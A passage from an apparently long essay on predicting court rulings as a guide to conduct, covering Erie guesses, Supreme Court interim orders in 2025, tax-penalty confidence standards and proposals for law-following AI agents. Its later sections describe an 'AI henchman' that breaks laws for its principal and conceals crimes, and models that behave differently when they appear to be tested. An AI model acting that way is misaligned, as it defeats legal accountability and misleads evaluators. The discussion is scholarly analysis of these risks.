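A federal trial judge can therefore depart from a Mississippi precedent if she predicts that the state's highest court will abandon it, but she must apply a US Supreme Court precedent even if she expects the Court to overrule it within a year. The difference is probably best explained by who can correct her. When she applies a Supreme Court precedent, the losing party can appeal, and the case may reach the Court, which has the power to overrule it. A party who loses in federal court on a question of state law has no right to take the case to the state's highest court, as DeWeerth had no right to take hers to New York's. If the federal courts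 don't allow for a coming change in state law, no other court can do so in that case. The rule for Supreme Court precedents also keeps the law uniform, since hundreds of trial judges would otherwise each estimate which precedents were about to be overruled.

### Counting the justices' votes

Judges did not always accept the second rule. Judge Learned Hand wrote in a 1944 dissent that a lower court's duty was to predict, as best it could, what would happen on appeal. Even he did not want lower courts to anticipate a doctrine that was still "in the womb of time".

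The strongest example in favor of letting lower courts anticipate an overruling is from 1942. The Supreme Court had ruled two years earlier that schools could require children to salute the flag, and West Virginia was expelling the children of Jehovah's Witnesses who refused. A federal court noted that four of the seven remaining justices who took part in that ruling had since publicly called it unsound, so it declined to follow the ruling and protected the children. The Supreme Court affirmed its decision in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). Under the later rule that lower courts must follow a Supreme Court precedent until the Court itself overrules it, the children would have stayed out of school until the Supreme Court decided their case, and families who could not afford an appeal would have lost.

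Evan Caminker gave prediction a qualified defense in *Precedent and Prediction* (1994). He contrasted a model in which a lower court follows its superior's past decisions with one in which it acts as the superior's proxy and asks how the superior would rule now. Under the proxy model, a correct forecast spares the parties an appeal and gives them the result they would eventually have obtained. The model also treats the lower court's place in the hierarchy as a reason to carry out what the higher court wants, not only what it has already written.

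In *Prediction and the Rule of Law* (1995), as Clerkin summarizes it, Michael Dorf objected mainly to judges forecasting rulings from the past votes and opinions of particular justices. People expect law to be impersonal, and if courts openly decide by counting which justices favor which side, people may come to see law as only the preferences of whoever holds office.

In 1976 a federal trial judge predicted that the Iowa Supreme Court would not apply a statute that stopped most injured passengers from suing their drivers, because justices who now formed a majority had called it unconstitutional or unwise in their opinions. The federal appeals court rejected his prediction and applied the statute, so the passenger lost. Four years later the Iowa court struck the statute down. Counting the justices' views had predicted its decision better than the appeals court's more conventional approach.

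But predictions based on the justices' likely votes can also be wrong. In 1992 many lawyers expected the Supreme Court to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision protecting the right to abortion, because new appointments seemed to have created a majority for doing so. Instead, three justices appointed by presidents who opposed *Roe* voted to preserve its central holding, which lasted another 30 years. Lower courts that had acted on the forecast would have denied people a right that the Court had not withdrawn.

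Dorf's objection seems weaker when the evidence is a justice's published argument. An opinion is a legal document, and a judge can ask whether its reasoning is likely to persuade a majority without considering who wrote it. The objection is strongest when the evidence is biographical, such as the party of the president who appointed a justice. The Iowa forecast fell between the two because the judge relied on published opinions but needed to know which of their authors were still on the court.

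An agent that copied the practice of federal judges would make limited use of forecasts. It could predict an unsettled rule from statutes, decisions and the reasons that courts give. It would treat the known views of individual judges as weak and disputed grounds for prediction, and would ignore their habits and vices. It would apply a standing Supreme Court precedent until the Court overruled it, even if a forecasting model put the chance of overruling at 95 percent. State law would be an exception to this last rule, because federal judges may sometimes anticipate a change there. They have been wrong in about a third of the cases that state courts later tested.

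### Interim orders

In 2025 the Supreme Court made the rule against anticipation harder to apply. The Court can suspend a lower court's order while an appeal continues, often within weeks and with little or no explanation. The party asking for a suspension must usually show, among other things, a fair prospect that a majority of the justices will eventually side with it, so an interim order is partly the Court's forecast of its own ruling.

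*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) held that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from being fired by the president without good cause. In 2025 President Trump fired members of several agencies with similar protections, and lower courts relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to reinstate them. In May the Supreme Court suspended two of those reinstatements in *Trump v. Wilcox*. When another court then reinstated three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Supreme Court suspended that order too, in *Trump v. Boyle* on July 23. It wrote that its interim orders "are not conclusive as to the merits" but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases".

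A month later, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Court voted five to four to suspend Judge William Young's ruling, which had restored canceled research grants. The majority relied on an interim order from April about teacher-training grants, which indicated that such claims belong in a different court. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that lower court judges may disagree with the Court's decisions but are "never free to defy them". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson compared the majority's approach to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Her complaint resembles Hart's description of a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says.

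Lower court judges responded in different ways. Young apologized from the bench in September, saying he had not understood that orders on the emergency docket were precedents. The next day Judge Allison Burroughs, ruling on Harvard's canceled grants, wrote that the recent emergency orders "have not been models of clarity". She thought it unhelpful to accuse judges of defiance when they were trying to find the right answer in quickly changing law.

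The two instructions conflicted in the case of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that *Humphrey's Executor* was about. On September 2, 2025, a federal appeals court voted two to one to let her return to work. The majority reasoned that the government had no real prospect of winning while that precedent stood, and that only the Supreme Court could overrule it. The dissenting judge thought *Wilcox* and *Boyle* required the court to keep her out for the time being. On September 22 the Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement and agreed to consider overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

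The appeals court had followed *Agostini*, but the Supreme Court temporarily reversed its decision. The two positions can be reconciled because whether a firing is lawful and who should hold the office during the lawsuit are separate questions. *Humphrey's Executor* still governed the first, and the interim orders were a guide to the second. Suppose the commission had used an AI agent to control its staff accounts, and on September 23 an official told it to shut off Slaughter's access. The agent could properly have done so because the Supreme Court had suspended the order that put her back in office. If the official had also asked it to record that the president had fired her lawfully, the agent should have declined, because the firing was unlawful under the governing precedent, which the Court had not yet overruled.

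## Tax advice and the odds of winning in court

People who file a US income tax return have to decide what the law requires, and in most cases no court checks their answer. If a deduction is doubtful, they can ask a lawyer or an accountant how likely it is to survive a challenge. Federal rules attach consequences to that estimate, so tax practice is probably the best working example of deciding how to comply with the law by predicting court rulings.

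In 1982 Congress created a penalty to deter the "audit lottery", in which taxpayers made doubtful claims and hoped that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would not examine their returns. The rules as of August 10, 2026 are in *Substantial understatement of income tax* on eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. The penalty adds 20 percent to the unpaid tax if a return substantially understates the tax, which for an individual means by more than both $5,000 and 10 percent of the correct tax. A taxpayer with a good enough legal argument escapes the penalty even if the argument fails, but she still has to pay the tax and interest.

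### Three levels of confidence

Tax advisers rank legal arguments on a scale. Smith's *Tax opinion confidence levels* lists six levels, five of which correspond to particular protections from penalties. Three of these matter most here.

A position generally has a reasonable basis if it rests reasonably on at least one recognized legal source, such as a statute or a court decision. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), to which the current regulation still refers, this is a "relatively high standard" that a merely arguable position does not meet. A position meets the next standard, substantial authority, if the sources supporting it have substantial weight compared with those against it. The highest of the three standards, "more likely than not", requires a greater than 50 percent chance that the position would survive a challenge.

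The regulation gives a number only for "more likely than not." Advisers' percentages for substantial authority and reasonable basis are conventions of the profession, and they vary. *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before*, by Wood LLP, a law firm that writes such opinions, puts substantial authority at about 40 percent and reasonable basis at 20 or 25 percent. The firm's *How Tax Opinions Help* also gives 40 percent for substantial authority but puts reasonable basis at about one in three. *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* gives 40 percent for substantial authority too, but only 10 to 20 percent for reasonable basis. The Tax Adviser pointed out in August 2026 that not all of these terms have clear definitions, and described its own percentages as approximate.

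The level determines what an ordinary taxpayer can do without risking the penalty. With substantial authority, she can claim the deduction without disclosing the position. With only a reasonable basis, she has to keep proper records and disclose the position, usually on Form 8275, which she attaches to her return. Disclosure does not protect her if she lacks a reasonable basis or if the deduction involves a tax shelter, an arrangement set up mainly to avoid tax.

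### Which sources count

Substantial authority is a doctrinal test under the regulation, though it sounds like a probability when advisers translate it into "40 percent". The regulation lists the sources that count, including statutes, regulations, treaties, court cases, congressional committee reports and several kinds of IRS document, and explains how to weigh them.

Suppose the owner of a trucking business deducts a large payment to a former partner. A revenue ruling, in which the IRS publishes its view of how the law applies to a set of facts, rejects such deductions without explaining why. A court has allowed one on nearly identical facts and explained how the statute applied. The court's reasoning adds weight to its decision, and the ruling carries less weight because it gives no reasons. A private letter ruling, which the IRS writes for a single taxpayer, weighs less than a revenue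 ruling, and very little once it is more than ten years old. The owner could have substantial authority from a well-reasoned reading of the statute, even if no case or ruling supported her.

This weighing can give a different result from a forecast of the owner's case. Treatises and tax professionals' opinions do not count as authority, even if a judge would find them persuasive, but the cases they cite do. The regulation also disregards where the owner lives when weighing unfavorable cases. If the federal appeals court for her state has rejected the deduction and two other appeals courts have allowed it, the court hearing her case would have to follow the first, and she would almost certainly lose there. The other two decisions might still give her substantial authority. If her own appeals court has allowed the deduction in a controlling precedent, she has substantial authority however many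 other courts disagree.

A forecaster would also take an expected change in the law into account, but under the regulation a decision remains an authority until a body with the power to overrule or modify it does so. The US Supreme Court similarly requires lower courts to follow its precedents until it overrules them itself. The taxpayer also needs substantial authority only on either the day she files or the last day of the tax year, so a later ruling against her does not make her liable for the penalty.

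The "more likely than not" standard requires a tax adviser to predict whether a position would succeed, but it limits the evidence she can use. She must analyze the facts and legal sources in the same way as for substantial authority and conclude in good faith that the position has a better than even chance of success. An adviser who relied only on her knowledge of the judge's temperament would not meet this standard, even if her forecast was accurate. An *Erie* guess, in which a federal judge predicts how a state's highest court would rule, limits the evidence in a similar way.

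The IRS office that disciplines tax advisers has now applied these requirements to AI. Its June guidance warns that "if the system's logic is opaque, reliance may be unreasonable", according to Mondaq's *IRS Office Of Professional Responsibility Issues Introductory Guidelines On Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026). Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) adds that advisers must treat AI drafts as a starting point and check the law and the facts themselves. A forecast of a 70 percent chance of winning, without reasons that anyone could check, would therefore be poor support for written advice, even from a well-calibrated model.

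### Leaving out the chance of an audit

Under the regulation, the chance that the IRS will not audit a return, or will audit it and overlook the item, is irrelevant to whether the taxpayer has substantial authority or a reasonable basis. Someone who cared only about the expected cost of a claim would start with the odds of an audit.

The same exclusion applies to advisers. Circular 230 is the Treasury's set of rules for lawyers, accountants and others who practice before the IRS. Section 10.37 forbids them, when giving written advice, to consider the possibility that the IRS will not audit the return or raise the matter (eCFR, current to August 6, 2026). Wood LLP explains that the adviser must assume there will be an audit, although audits are rare.

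Congress put a stricter version in the tax code for certain avoidance transactions. To escape a penalty, a taxpayer must reasonably believe that her treatment is more likely than not correct. According to the text on OpenJurist, that belief must relate "solely to the taxpayer's chances of success on the merits". She cannot count the chance of a settlement, which might make a weak position look worth taking.

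Under these rules, an adviser leaves out q, the chance that the matter reaches a court, and keeps p, the chance of losing there, as both were defined in the example of the courier at the park gate. The adviser therefore reports the predicted ruling, not the predicted sanction. Luban's imagined tax lawyer, who answers a question about liability by explaining the odds of an audit, would break these rules if she evaluated a position that way in writing. But the client can still look up audit rates and work out the chance of a sanction herself.

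### A deduction worth $100,000

Suppose the deduction would reduce the trucking owner's tax from $400,000 to $300,000. Her adviser thinks there is a 30 percent chance a court would allow it, and the IRS audits 2 percent of returns like hers. For simplicity, assume that any audit would challenge the deduction, that she would fight the case to judgment, and that there would be no interest or legal fees.

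If a bad man in her position also counted the odds of an audit, he would claim the deduction. He would owe the $100,000 and a $20,000 penalty only if the IRS audited him and a court then ruled against him, so his expected payment would be 0.02 × 0.7 × $120,000, or $1,680.

| Choice | Paid with the return | Expected later payment, 2% audit rate | Expected later payment, certain audit |
|---|---|---|---|
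| Leave the deduction out | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Claim it without disclosure | $0 | $1,680 | $84,000 |
| Claim it on Form 8275, with a reasonable basis | $0 | $1,400 | $70,000 |

He would claim it even if an audit were certain, because $84,000 is less than $100,000. Money alone would deter him only if the penalty were about 43 percent of the tax with certain audits, or about 70 times the tax at the 2 percent audit rate. Leaving the odds of an audit out of a forecast of sanctions is therefore not enough to make it a standard of conduct. The tax rules also require arguments of a minimum strength, however small the penalty.

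At 30 percent, the deduction is not "more likely than not" correct, and it falls short of the 40 percent that advisers associate with substantial authority. That figure is only a convention, so the adviser would still have to weigh the sources. Suppose she does and concludes that the owner does not have substantial authority. Whether there is a reasonable basis then depends on which percentage she uses. The deduction qualifies if the threshold is 20 or 25 percent but not if it is one in three, and both figures come from the same law firm.

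If the adviser finds a reasonable basis, the owner can claim the deduction and disclose it on Form 8275 without risking this penalty, and the adviser can sign the return. Circular 230 bars her from knowingly signing a return if the position lacks a reasonable basis, or if it lacks substantial authority and the owner won't disclose it. She must also tell the owner about any penalties that are reasonably likely to apply and any chance to avoid them by disclosure.

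Disclosure saves the owner $20,000 if she loses, but it also draws the IRS's attention to the deduction. If disclosure raised the chance of an audit from 2 percent to more than 2.4 percent, the bad man would do better to keep quiet and risk the penalty. Disclosure therefore appeals mainly to someone willing to have the question decided. It also gives the IRS a chance to test the adviser's forecast, which the agency would not get from an agent that silently acted on its own prediction.

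An AI agent that prepared the return and refused to claim anything more likely than not to lose in court would leave the deduction out. That is stricter than the rules for human taxpayers, who may claim the deduction if they disclose it. But the penalty rules only determine how strong an argument the owner needs to avoid a penalty, and they do not reduce the tax she owes. Under the regulation, there can be substantial authority for more than one position on the same item, but two conflicting positions cannot both give the correct tax. If the owner asks the agent how much she owes, it should answer $400,000 if the better reading of the law supports that figure. If she asks whether she may claim the deduction, it can say yes, provided that the deduction has a reasonable basis and she discloses it.

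### Effort and good faith

A taxpayer who meets none of these standards can still avoid the penalty by showing that she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. This defense is in a separate regulation, section 1.6664-4. CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations, still listed that section in February 2026, and the August text of the understatement rule refers to it.

The most important factor in deciding whether a taxpayer had reasonable cause is generally how much effort they made to work out the correct tax, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). An honest misunderstanding of the law can be enough if it is reasonable given the taxpayer's experience and education. The regulation gives the example, reproduced in Tax Notes, of a man who disliked preparing his returns, put it off until April 15 and mailed one full of errors before midnight. He did not have reasonable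 cause, even though some of the errors were against his own interest.

So two people can make the same mistake on the same line, and only one of them pays the penalty. Here the penalty depends on how someone tried to find out what the law required, as well as on whether she followed it. None of the forecasts in the worked example contains information about that effort.

### Soft estimates and sharp lines

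The percentages look more precise than they are. When the Treasury asked for comments in the 1990s on how to define a reasonable basis, some commentators wanted to restore the description in an earlier regulation, and others wanted to equate the term with two other verbal standards (Federal Register, 1995). The final rule described the reasonable basis standard only as "significantly higher" than the standard for a position that is not frivolous.

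Advisers also have little chance to learn whether their estimates are right. If the IRS audits 2 percent of returns and many disputes settle, courts test few of the advisers' opinions, and those few are not a random sample. Even with a random sample, an adviser would need about 400 decided cases to reliably distinguish positions that win 40 percent of the time from positions that win a third of the time. An estimate of "about 40 percent" still gives a client a better idea of her risk than the word "substantial", as long as nobody treats it as a measurement.

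Clients also have an interest in what a tax opinion concludes. Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* acknowledges that clients generally want the opinion to be as strong as possible, and describes the opinion writer as having to balance pleasing the client against staying within professional limits. Frost Brown Todd's *A Taxpayer's Consumer Guide to Substantial Authority Tax Opinions* lists avoiding disclosure among the things clients hope to get from an opinion.

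A client can get a favorable estimate of the odds without anyone being dishonest. Suppose advisers' estimates for the trucking deduction average 30 percent, with a standard deviation of eight points. About one adviser in nine or ten would then put the odds at 40 percent or higher. If the owner asked five advisers independently, there would be about a 43 percent chance that at least one would give her an estimate that high. She could seek a higher estimate more cheaply by repeatedly asking a language model, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that models sometimes change their answers when asked the same legal question again.

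Under the regulations, such an opinion is not an authority, and the taxpayer's own belief that she has substantial authority is irrelevant, so the owner cannot create substantial authority by paying for a letter. The letter could still help her show good faith. Under Circular 230, an adviser cannot reasonably rely on someone she knows, or should know, has a conflict of interest that the circular prohibits. But these rules are weaker against a client who collects five opinions and shows the IRS only the best one, because the selection is hard to detect from that opinion alone.

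Another criticism is that the consequences change abruptly while the strength of an argument changes gradually. If the owner did not disclose her position and lost, she would owe a $20,000 penalty if her argument fell just short of substantial authority, but no penalty if it were slightly better. An adviser who estimates a 30 percent chance of winning, and could be wrong by ten points either way, cannot rule out 20 percent, which is too low for a reasonable basis by some advisers' figures, or 40 percent, which is their figure for substantial authority. Congress could replace the cutoff with a penalty that grew as the argument got weaker, but the IRS would then have to assign a number to the strength of every losing argument.

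## The proposal that AI agents act on predicted rulings

Federal judges predict how state courts would rule, and tax advisers estimate how a court would treat a deduction, because someone has to act before a court decides. An AI agent that handles thousands of small tasks a day would be in that position far more often. In the fourth of ten open questions at the end of their article, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss having law-following agents act on predicted court rulings. They find the idea appealing but do not adopt it.

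### The AI henchman

O'Keefe and colleagues consider agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They assume such an agent is loyal, meaning it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and on the principal's instructions. They contrast the law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so benefits the principal on balance.

A henchman would still obey the law much of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would be far worse for him than a late delivery. But a henchman would also be good at avoiding legal consequences. It would have no reason to testify against its principal in exchange for a lighter sentence, and it might hide a crime even from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. In the park example, the sanction rule treated the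 chance of ending up in court as fixed. A henchman could lower that chance by sending couriers through while the warden is at lunch.

O'Keefe and colleagues liken the henchman to Holmes's bad man, who on some readings treats the law only as a set of incentives. They add in a footnote that, on Luban's reading of Holmes, the henchman is closer to a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and obstructs collection. Unlike Luban's bad man, who obeys or pays, a henchman would also work out how to keep the matter away from the court and how to escape the court's order.

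They propose instead an agent modeled on Hart's internal point of view. Whether a machine can hold that attitude is contested, so they ask only that it behave like someone who thinks the law imposes obligations. Such an agent would keep the courier out of the park at lunchtime too.

They think the need for this is greatest in government. An official who wants to seize power today depends on soldiers, police officers and clerks, and any of them may refuse an illegal order, partly because they could go to prison for obeying it. A government staffed by AI henchmen would lack that protection.

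### The agent's own judgment or a court's

An agent that refuses illegal orders has to decide which orders are illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues first consider letting it rely on its own reading of the law. They worry that it might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and that acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. For example, an agent that processes pensions might conclude that the legislature had no power to create the pension agency, and stop all payments. A law professor could publish the same argument without interrupting any payments. The agent might also find that the law gives no answer.

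An agent that predicts rulings defers to people who already have the authority to interpret the law. Courts settle disputes when the law is controversial or unclear, and most American lawyers accept that judges have a special role in saying what the law is. But departmentalists deny that courts have supremacy over the other branches of government in interpreting the Constitution, so a designer who chose to predict courts would already have rejected their theories.

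O'Keefe and colleagues also want a way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation or merely rationalizing. Forecasts make this easier than legal arguments do, but only where courts rule often. There, anyone can score a few hundred forecasts against later rulings, while a skilled advocate can write a plausible argument for many different conclusions.

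Holmes's bad man combines a motive with a method for finding out what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues reject the motive but borrow the method. They acknowledge the theoretical criticism of the prediction theory but reply, again in a footnote, that prediction may be a justified way to decide how to act under legal uncertainty even if the theory is wrong about the nature of law. A henchman and a law-following agent could both estimate a 70 percent chance of a fine for the scooter. The henchman would then factor in the chance of being caught and weigh the expected fine against the $2 gain, while the law-following agent would keep the courier out on the 70 percent estimate alone.

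This resolves the tension, but it gives prediction a smaller role than Holmes did, since the justification covers only uncertain law. An agent would first have to judge whether the law was uncertain, and the forecast is a poor guide to that. Stiglitz's model, for example, predicted votes more accurately in the Supreme Court's 6–3 cases than in its unanimous ones.

### Which court, and on what date

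O'Keefe and colleagues refer to "a court" and "an appropriate court" without saying which one. Suppose the park straddles a county line. Under the same rule, the magistrate on the east side fines seven in ten scooter riders, and the one on the west side fines one in ten. An agent that predicted the ruling of whichever magistrate would hear the case would send couriers through the western half. Choosing that route for its lenient magistrate would break no law, but the choice would not be based on what the rule forbids.

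Predicting the rulings of a court with authority over both magistrates removes the reason for the detour. Federal judges do something similar when they make an *Erie* guess about how a state's highest court would rule. But data is scarce, because a higher court has decided few or no park cases. The forecaster then depends more on the court's written reasons in similar cases and less on the record of who won.

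The agent also needs to know which date its prediction is for. If the courier rides through today, a magistrate might hear the case in six months, and by then the council may have appointed a more lenient one. Holmes's client would want a forecast for the day of the hearing, since that is when he would have to pay, but a principal who wants to obey the law needs to know what it requires on the day of the ride. A designer could tell the agent to predict how the court would rule if it heard the case today, using only the statutes and decisions now in force. Such an agent would be late to notice a change like the one in New York's car-accident cases, but it would not treat a rumored appointment as permission to ride.

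### How much doubt is too much

O'Keefe and colleagues suspect that an agent should sometimes be able to take actions that it predicts may be unlawful. One reason is that it is often hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts. Another is that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They also think some laws matter far more than others, and contrast murder with jaywalking. In the park example, the threshold t depended on the harm of an unlawful act compared with the harm of a needless refusal, so an agent would need a different threshold for each kind of law.

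A low threshold for refusing is not always the cautious choice. The workshop report published by Lawfare considers autonomous weapons, where an agent that is too permissive harms civilians, but one that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target endangers the soldiers who rely on it.

The same p can also describe two different risks. Suppose the chance of a fine is 40 percent because four in ten magistrates fine scooter riders and the court assigns cases at random. If an agent sends 1,000 couriers through and every case reaches court, there will be about 400 fines. Now suppose that all the magistrates will follow an appeal court, and there is a 40 percent chance that it will count the scooter as a vehicle. Then there will be either no fines or 1,000. An agent that goes ahead whenever p is below one half will send all the couriers in both situations. In the second, it would serve its principal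 better by sending one courier and waiting for the ruling before sending the rest.

### A court the agent could sway

O'Keefe and colleagues would not let an agent predicting a ruling assume that it could bribe or intimidate judges or jurors, hide evidence from the court, commit perjury or persuade the president to grant a pardon. They reason that such methods may change the outcome of a case but do not seem to bear on whether the conduct at issue would be legal. They compare the restriction to the *Erie* guess, in which a federal court cannot rely on a state justice being easily bribed.

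Their reason also applies to some lawful influences. Suppose the pharmacy's agent can write an excellent brief, while the warden presents his own case without a lawyer, and this lowers the chance of a fine from 70 percent to 45 percent. With a threshold of one half, the agent now allows the scooter through the park, although the law hasn't changed. Or suppose the courier switches off the motor whenever she sees the warden, so that he can never prove it was running. The agent would correctly predict an acquittal, but she has still ridden a motorized scooter through the park.

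To rule out these cases, a designer could have the agent predict what the court would decide if it knew the same facts as the agent and heard competent arguments from both sides. Real courts often lack those facts or arguments, so a model trained on their past rulings would estimate something slightly different. Engineers would have to correct for missing evidence and unequal lawyers without any record of how courts would have ruled otherwise.

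Acting on a forecast can also make the agent itself break the law. In an example from Lawfare, an agent learns that men commit more violent crimes than women and so refuses a man's request that it would accept from a woman, which could breach antidiscrimination law. An agent that predicts rulings could easily make the same mistake. If a magistrate fines men more often than women for riding the same scooter, the most accurate forecast depends on the rider's sex.

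### Questions that no court will answer

O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent would struggle to apply the prediction theory to many rules that bind the executive branch, because those rules are, in a phrase they quote, "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form".

Applied literally, the predicted-ruling rule would not constrain an agent when nobody can sue. Suppose a statute requires the parks department to keep its paths fit for wheelchairs but gives nobody the right to sue. The mayor tells the agent that manages the budget to spend the repair money on fireworks. If anyone sued, a court would dismiss the case without deciding whether the order was legal. The probability of a ruling against the order is therefore close to zero, and the agent would carry it out. Immunity, which protects many officials from being sued, has a similar effect.

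The designer could have the agent assume that a court would reach the merits, much as a tax adviser must assume that the IRS will examine the return, and then predict the ruling. Such a prediction makes sense, but if no court has interpreted the statute, nobody can score the agent's predictions or check their calibration. The agent would have to work from the words of the statute and from decisions about similar statutes.

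Agents could instead predict how the government's own lawyers would interpret the law. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, issues legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether requiring agents to refuse the president's interpretation would intrude on the president's authority, and leave the question open. If agents always accepted that interpretation, the executive branch would decide when its own agents could refuse its orders. This seriously weakens the case for prediction, because O'Keefe and colleagues think law-following agents matter most in government, where courts often cannot rule.

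### When to ask a lawyer

An agent could refer the questions it finds difficult to human lawyers. The Lawfare workshop report says agents should probably consult lawyers in some situations, but that doing so for every legal question would make them much less efficient.

The threshold can help identify when a conclusive legal answer is worth paying for. If a needless refusal at the gate costs $2 and an unlawful crossing does $8 of harm, the threshold is a 20 percent probability that crossing is unlawful. At a probability of 70 percent, the agent refuses, and its expected loss is 0.3 × $2, or 60 cents. Paying a lawyer $300 makes no sense for one delivery, but an agent that turns back 200 couriers a day loses an expected $120 a day, so a conclusive answer would pay for itself within three days.

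A lawyer can seldom give a conclusive answer. If her advice could only move the estimate to somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, the agent would refuse whatever she said, so even free advice would be useless. The agent should therefore consult a lawyer only when her answer could move the estimate across the threshold and the question comes up often or has high stakes.

### Whether a restricted forecast is just legal reasoning

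Each restriction excludes evidence that someone who cared only about accuracy would use. The table lists what the agent at the park gate would still have to work out.

| Restriction on the forecast | Evidence it excludes | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the court above both magistrates | Which magistrate sits on which side | How that court reads rules like this one |
| Use the law on the day of the ride | Expected appointments and repeals | Which rules and decisions are in force |
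| Assume that the court knows the facts | Gaps in the warden's proof | Whether the rule covers what the courier did |
| Assume competent argument on both sides | The quality of the pharmacy's lawyer | Which side has the better argument |
| Assume that the court reaches the merits | Limits on who can sue | What the rule requires |
| Ignore bribes, bias and haste | The habits of particular judges | Which reasons a court could publish |

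A lawyer reasoning from doctrine asks the questions in the last column. Even so, a properly restricted forecast would be equivalent to doctrinal reasoning only if the restrictions also excluded judges' honest mistakes, because forecasting how a court would rule if it were informed, impartial and right about the law amounts to stating the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't go that far. Their examples exclude corruption and deceit, but not good-faith misreadings of the law. In the choice-of-law experiment, more than half of the judges sitting in South Dakota apparently applied the law of the state where the car crashed. The place of injury is a respectable reason that any of them could have given in a published opinion, and none of the six restrictions excludes it. An agent that followed all six could still predict $250,000 for the injured passenger, although the better reading of South Dakota's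 standard gives her $600,000.

The proposal excludes bribes because they have no bearing on whether conduct is legal, but that reason seems to exclude many honest mistakes too, such as a magistrate's misreading of the law. Mistakes by a state's highest court are different because lower courts have to follow its holdings, so its mistakes can become the law. An agent applying this reasoning consistently would allow for the highest court's expected mistakes and disregard the magistrate's.

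A strict follower of Holmes would reject the reasoning, since it assumes that conduct can be legal or illegal regardless of what the courts would do. He could instead defend the ban by arguing that an agent that counts on bribery has a reason to bribe. That argument covers the agent's own misconduct, but it doesn't explain why a forecaster should ignore a bribe that someone else has already paid, when counting it would make the forecast more accurate. To explain that, he would have to say that the corrupt ruling would be wrong.

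Prediction also still differs from doctrinal reasoning when the arguments are evenly balanced. Doctrinal agents from different developers might then settle the same question differently, while predicting agents would all be trying to predict the same court's ruling.

The restrictions are harder to enforce than to list. Even if developers withhold the judge's name and the party's sex from a model, its forecast may still rely on another shortcut, like the word "represented" in the Strasbourg cases.

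### Reasons to go with the forecast

The workshop brought more than forty scholars, mainly from law and computer science, to the University of Cambridge in August 2025. Its report, which Lawfare published in May 2026, summarizes the discussion without recording a consensus. It calls judgment prediction a crucial task for law-following AI, since people may want agents to decide what is legal by predicting how courts would rule, but adds that prediction is not enough. Someone who wants to contest an agent's decision, or hold a person liable for it, has to know the reasons for it.

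One way to provide them is an argument graph, a diagram that breaks a legal argument into steps and shows which steps support which conclusions. An example is the model of the right to a fair trial built from 35 yes-or-no questions. Lawfare reports that researchers are still working on combining such graphs with language models.

Designers will also have to decide how an agent interprets laws. The workshop report asks whether it should be textualist, giving most weight to the words of a statute, or purposivist, giving more weight to the statute's aim. Prediction avoids the need to choose one method, since the agent can use the method of the court whose ruling it predicts. An agent dispatching couriers in two states might then read the same park rule literally in one state and by its purpose in the other, as local lawyers would.

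An agent could combine a forecast with reasons. It might tell the courier that the scooter has a motor, that the appeal court stressed danger to pedestrians when it upheld a moped rider's fine, and that it expects the same result here. The agent could pass the question to a person if it forecast a fine but found no reason that a court might publish, or if it had a strong legal argument that it expected the court to reject. This check works only if the reasons affect the answer, but when researchers swapped the legal authority a language model had cited, the verdict often stayed the same.

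### Loopholes and good behavior under test

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) accepts the legal side of the proposal but doubts the technical side. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer aligning agents with the law to aligning them with moral values chosen by developers, because legislatures make laws through democratic procedures and courts can settle what those laws mean. Hernandez Delgado objects that they never explain why obedience to law should be easier to build into a machine than any other goal.

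She also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. Following the letter may defeat the law's purpose. To follow the spirit, an agent has to work out what that purpose is, which she thinks requires moral or social judgment and so brings back the disagreements about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

Prediction offers a partial answer to this dilemma, though her paper does not discuss it. Judges regularly deal with loopholes, so an agent that predicts their rulings does not itself have to choose between the letter and the spirit of the law. Suppose a courier company adds pedals that nobody uses to its scooters and calls them bicycles. An agent that followed the letter of a rule exempting bicycles might exempt the scooters, while an agent that predicted rulings would probably expect the court to deny the exemption.

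An agent that looks for a permitted way to do something may choose the plan whose risk it has most underestimated. Suppose it considers 20 versions of a plan, each with a 40 percent chance of losing in court, and its estimates have random, independent errors with a standard deviation of ten points. The chance that at least one version appears to have less than a 20 percent risk of losing is about 37 percent. With 100 versions, it is 90 percent. Forecasts that are well calibrated on ordinary cases could therefore still badly underestimate the risk of plans an agent selects because they look safe.

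Hernandez Delgado worries most about "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while being tested and stops when supervision weakens. She cites a study of 25 language models in which five changed how readily they produced harmful output depending on whether they appeared to be in testing or in real use. More encouragingly, she reports that when researchers gave eight models 322 prompts openly asking for help violating the laws of war, most of the models refused more than 90 percent of them. The requested conduct was plainly illegal, so the results provide little evidence of how agents would handle unsettled law, where they would need prediction.

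Her remedies include repeated legal tests under varied conditions and monitoring after release. She points out that legal systems do not assume all citizens obey the law, and thinks they should expect violations by AI agents as well.

### Cases that nobody brings

An error in a model that thousands of businesses use affects all of them at once, while an error in one lawyer's forecast affects only her clients. The businesses' reliance on the model can also prevent anyone from discovering the error.

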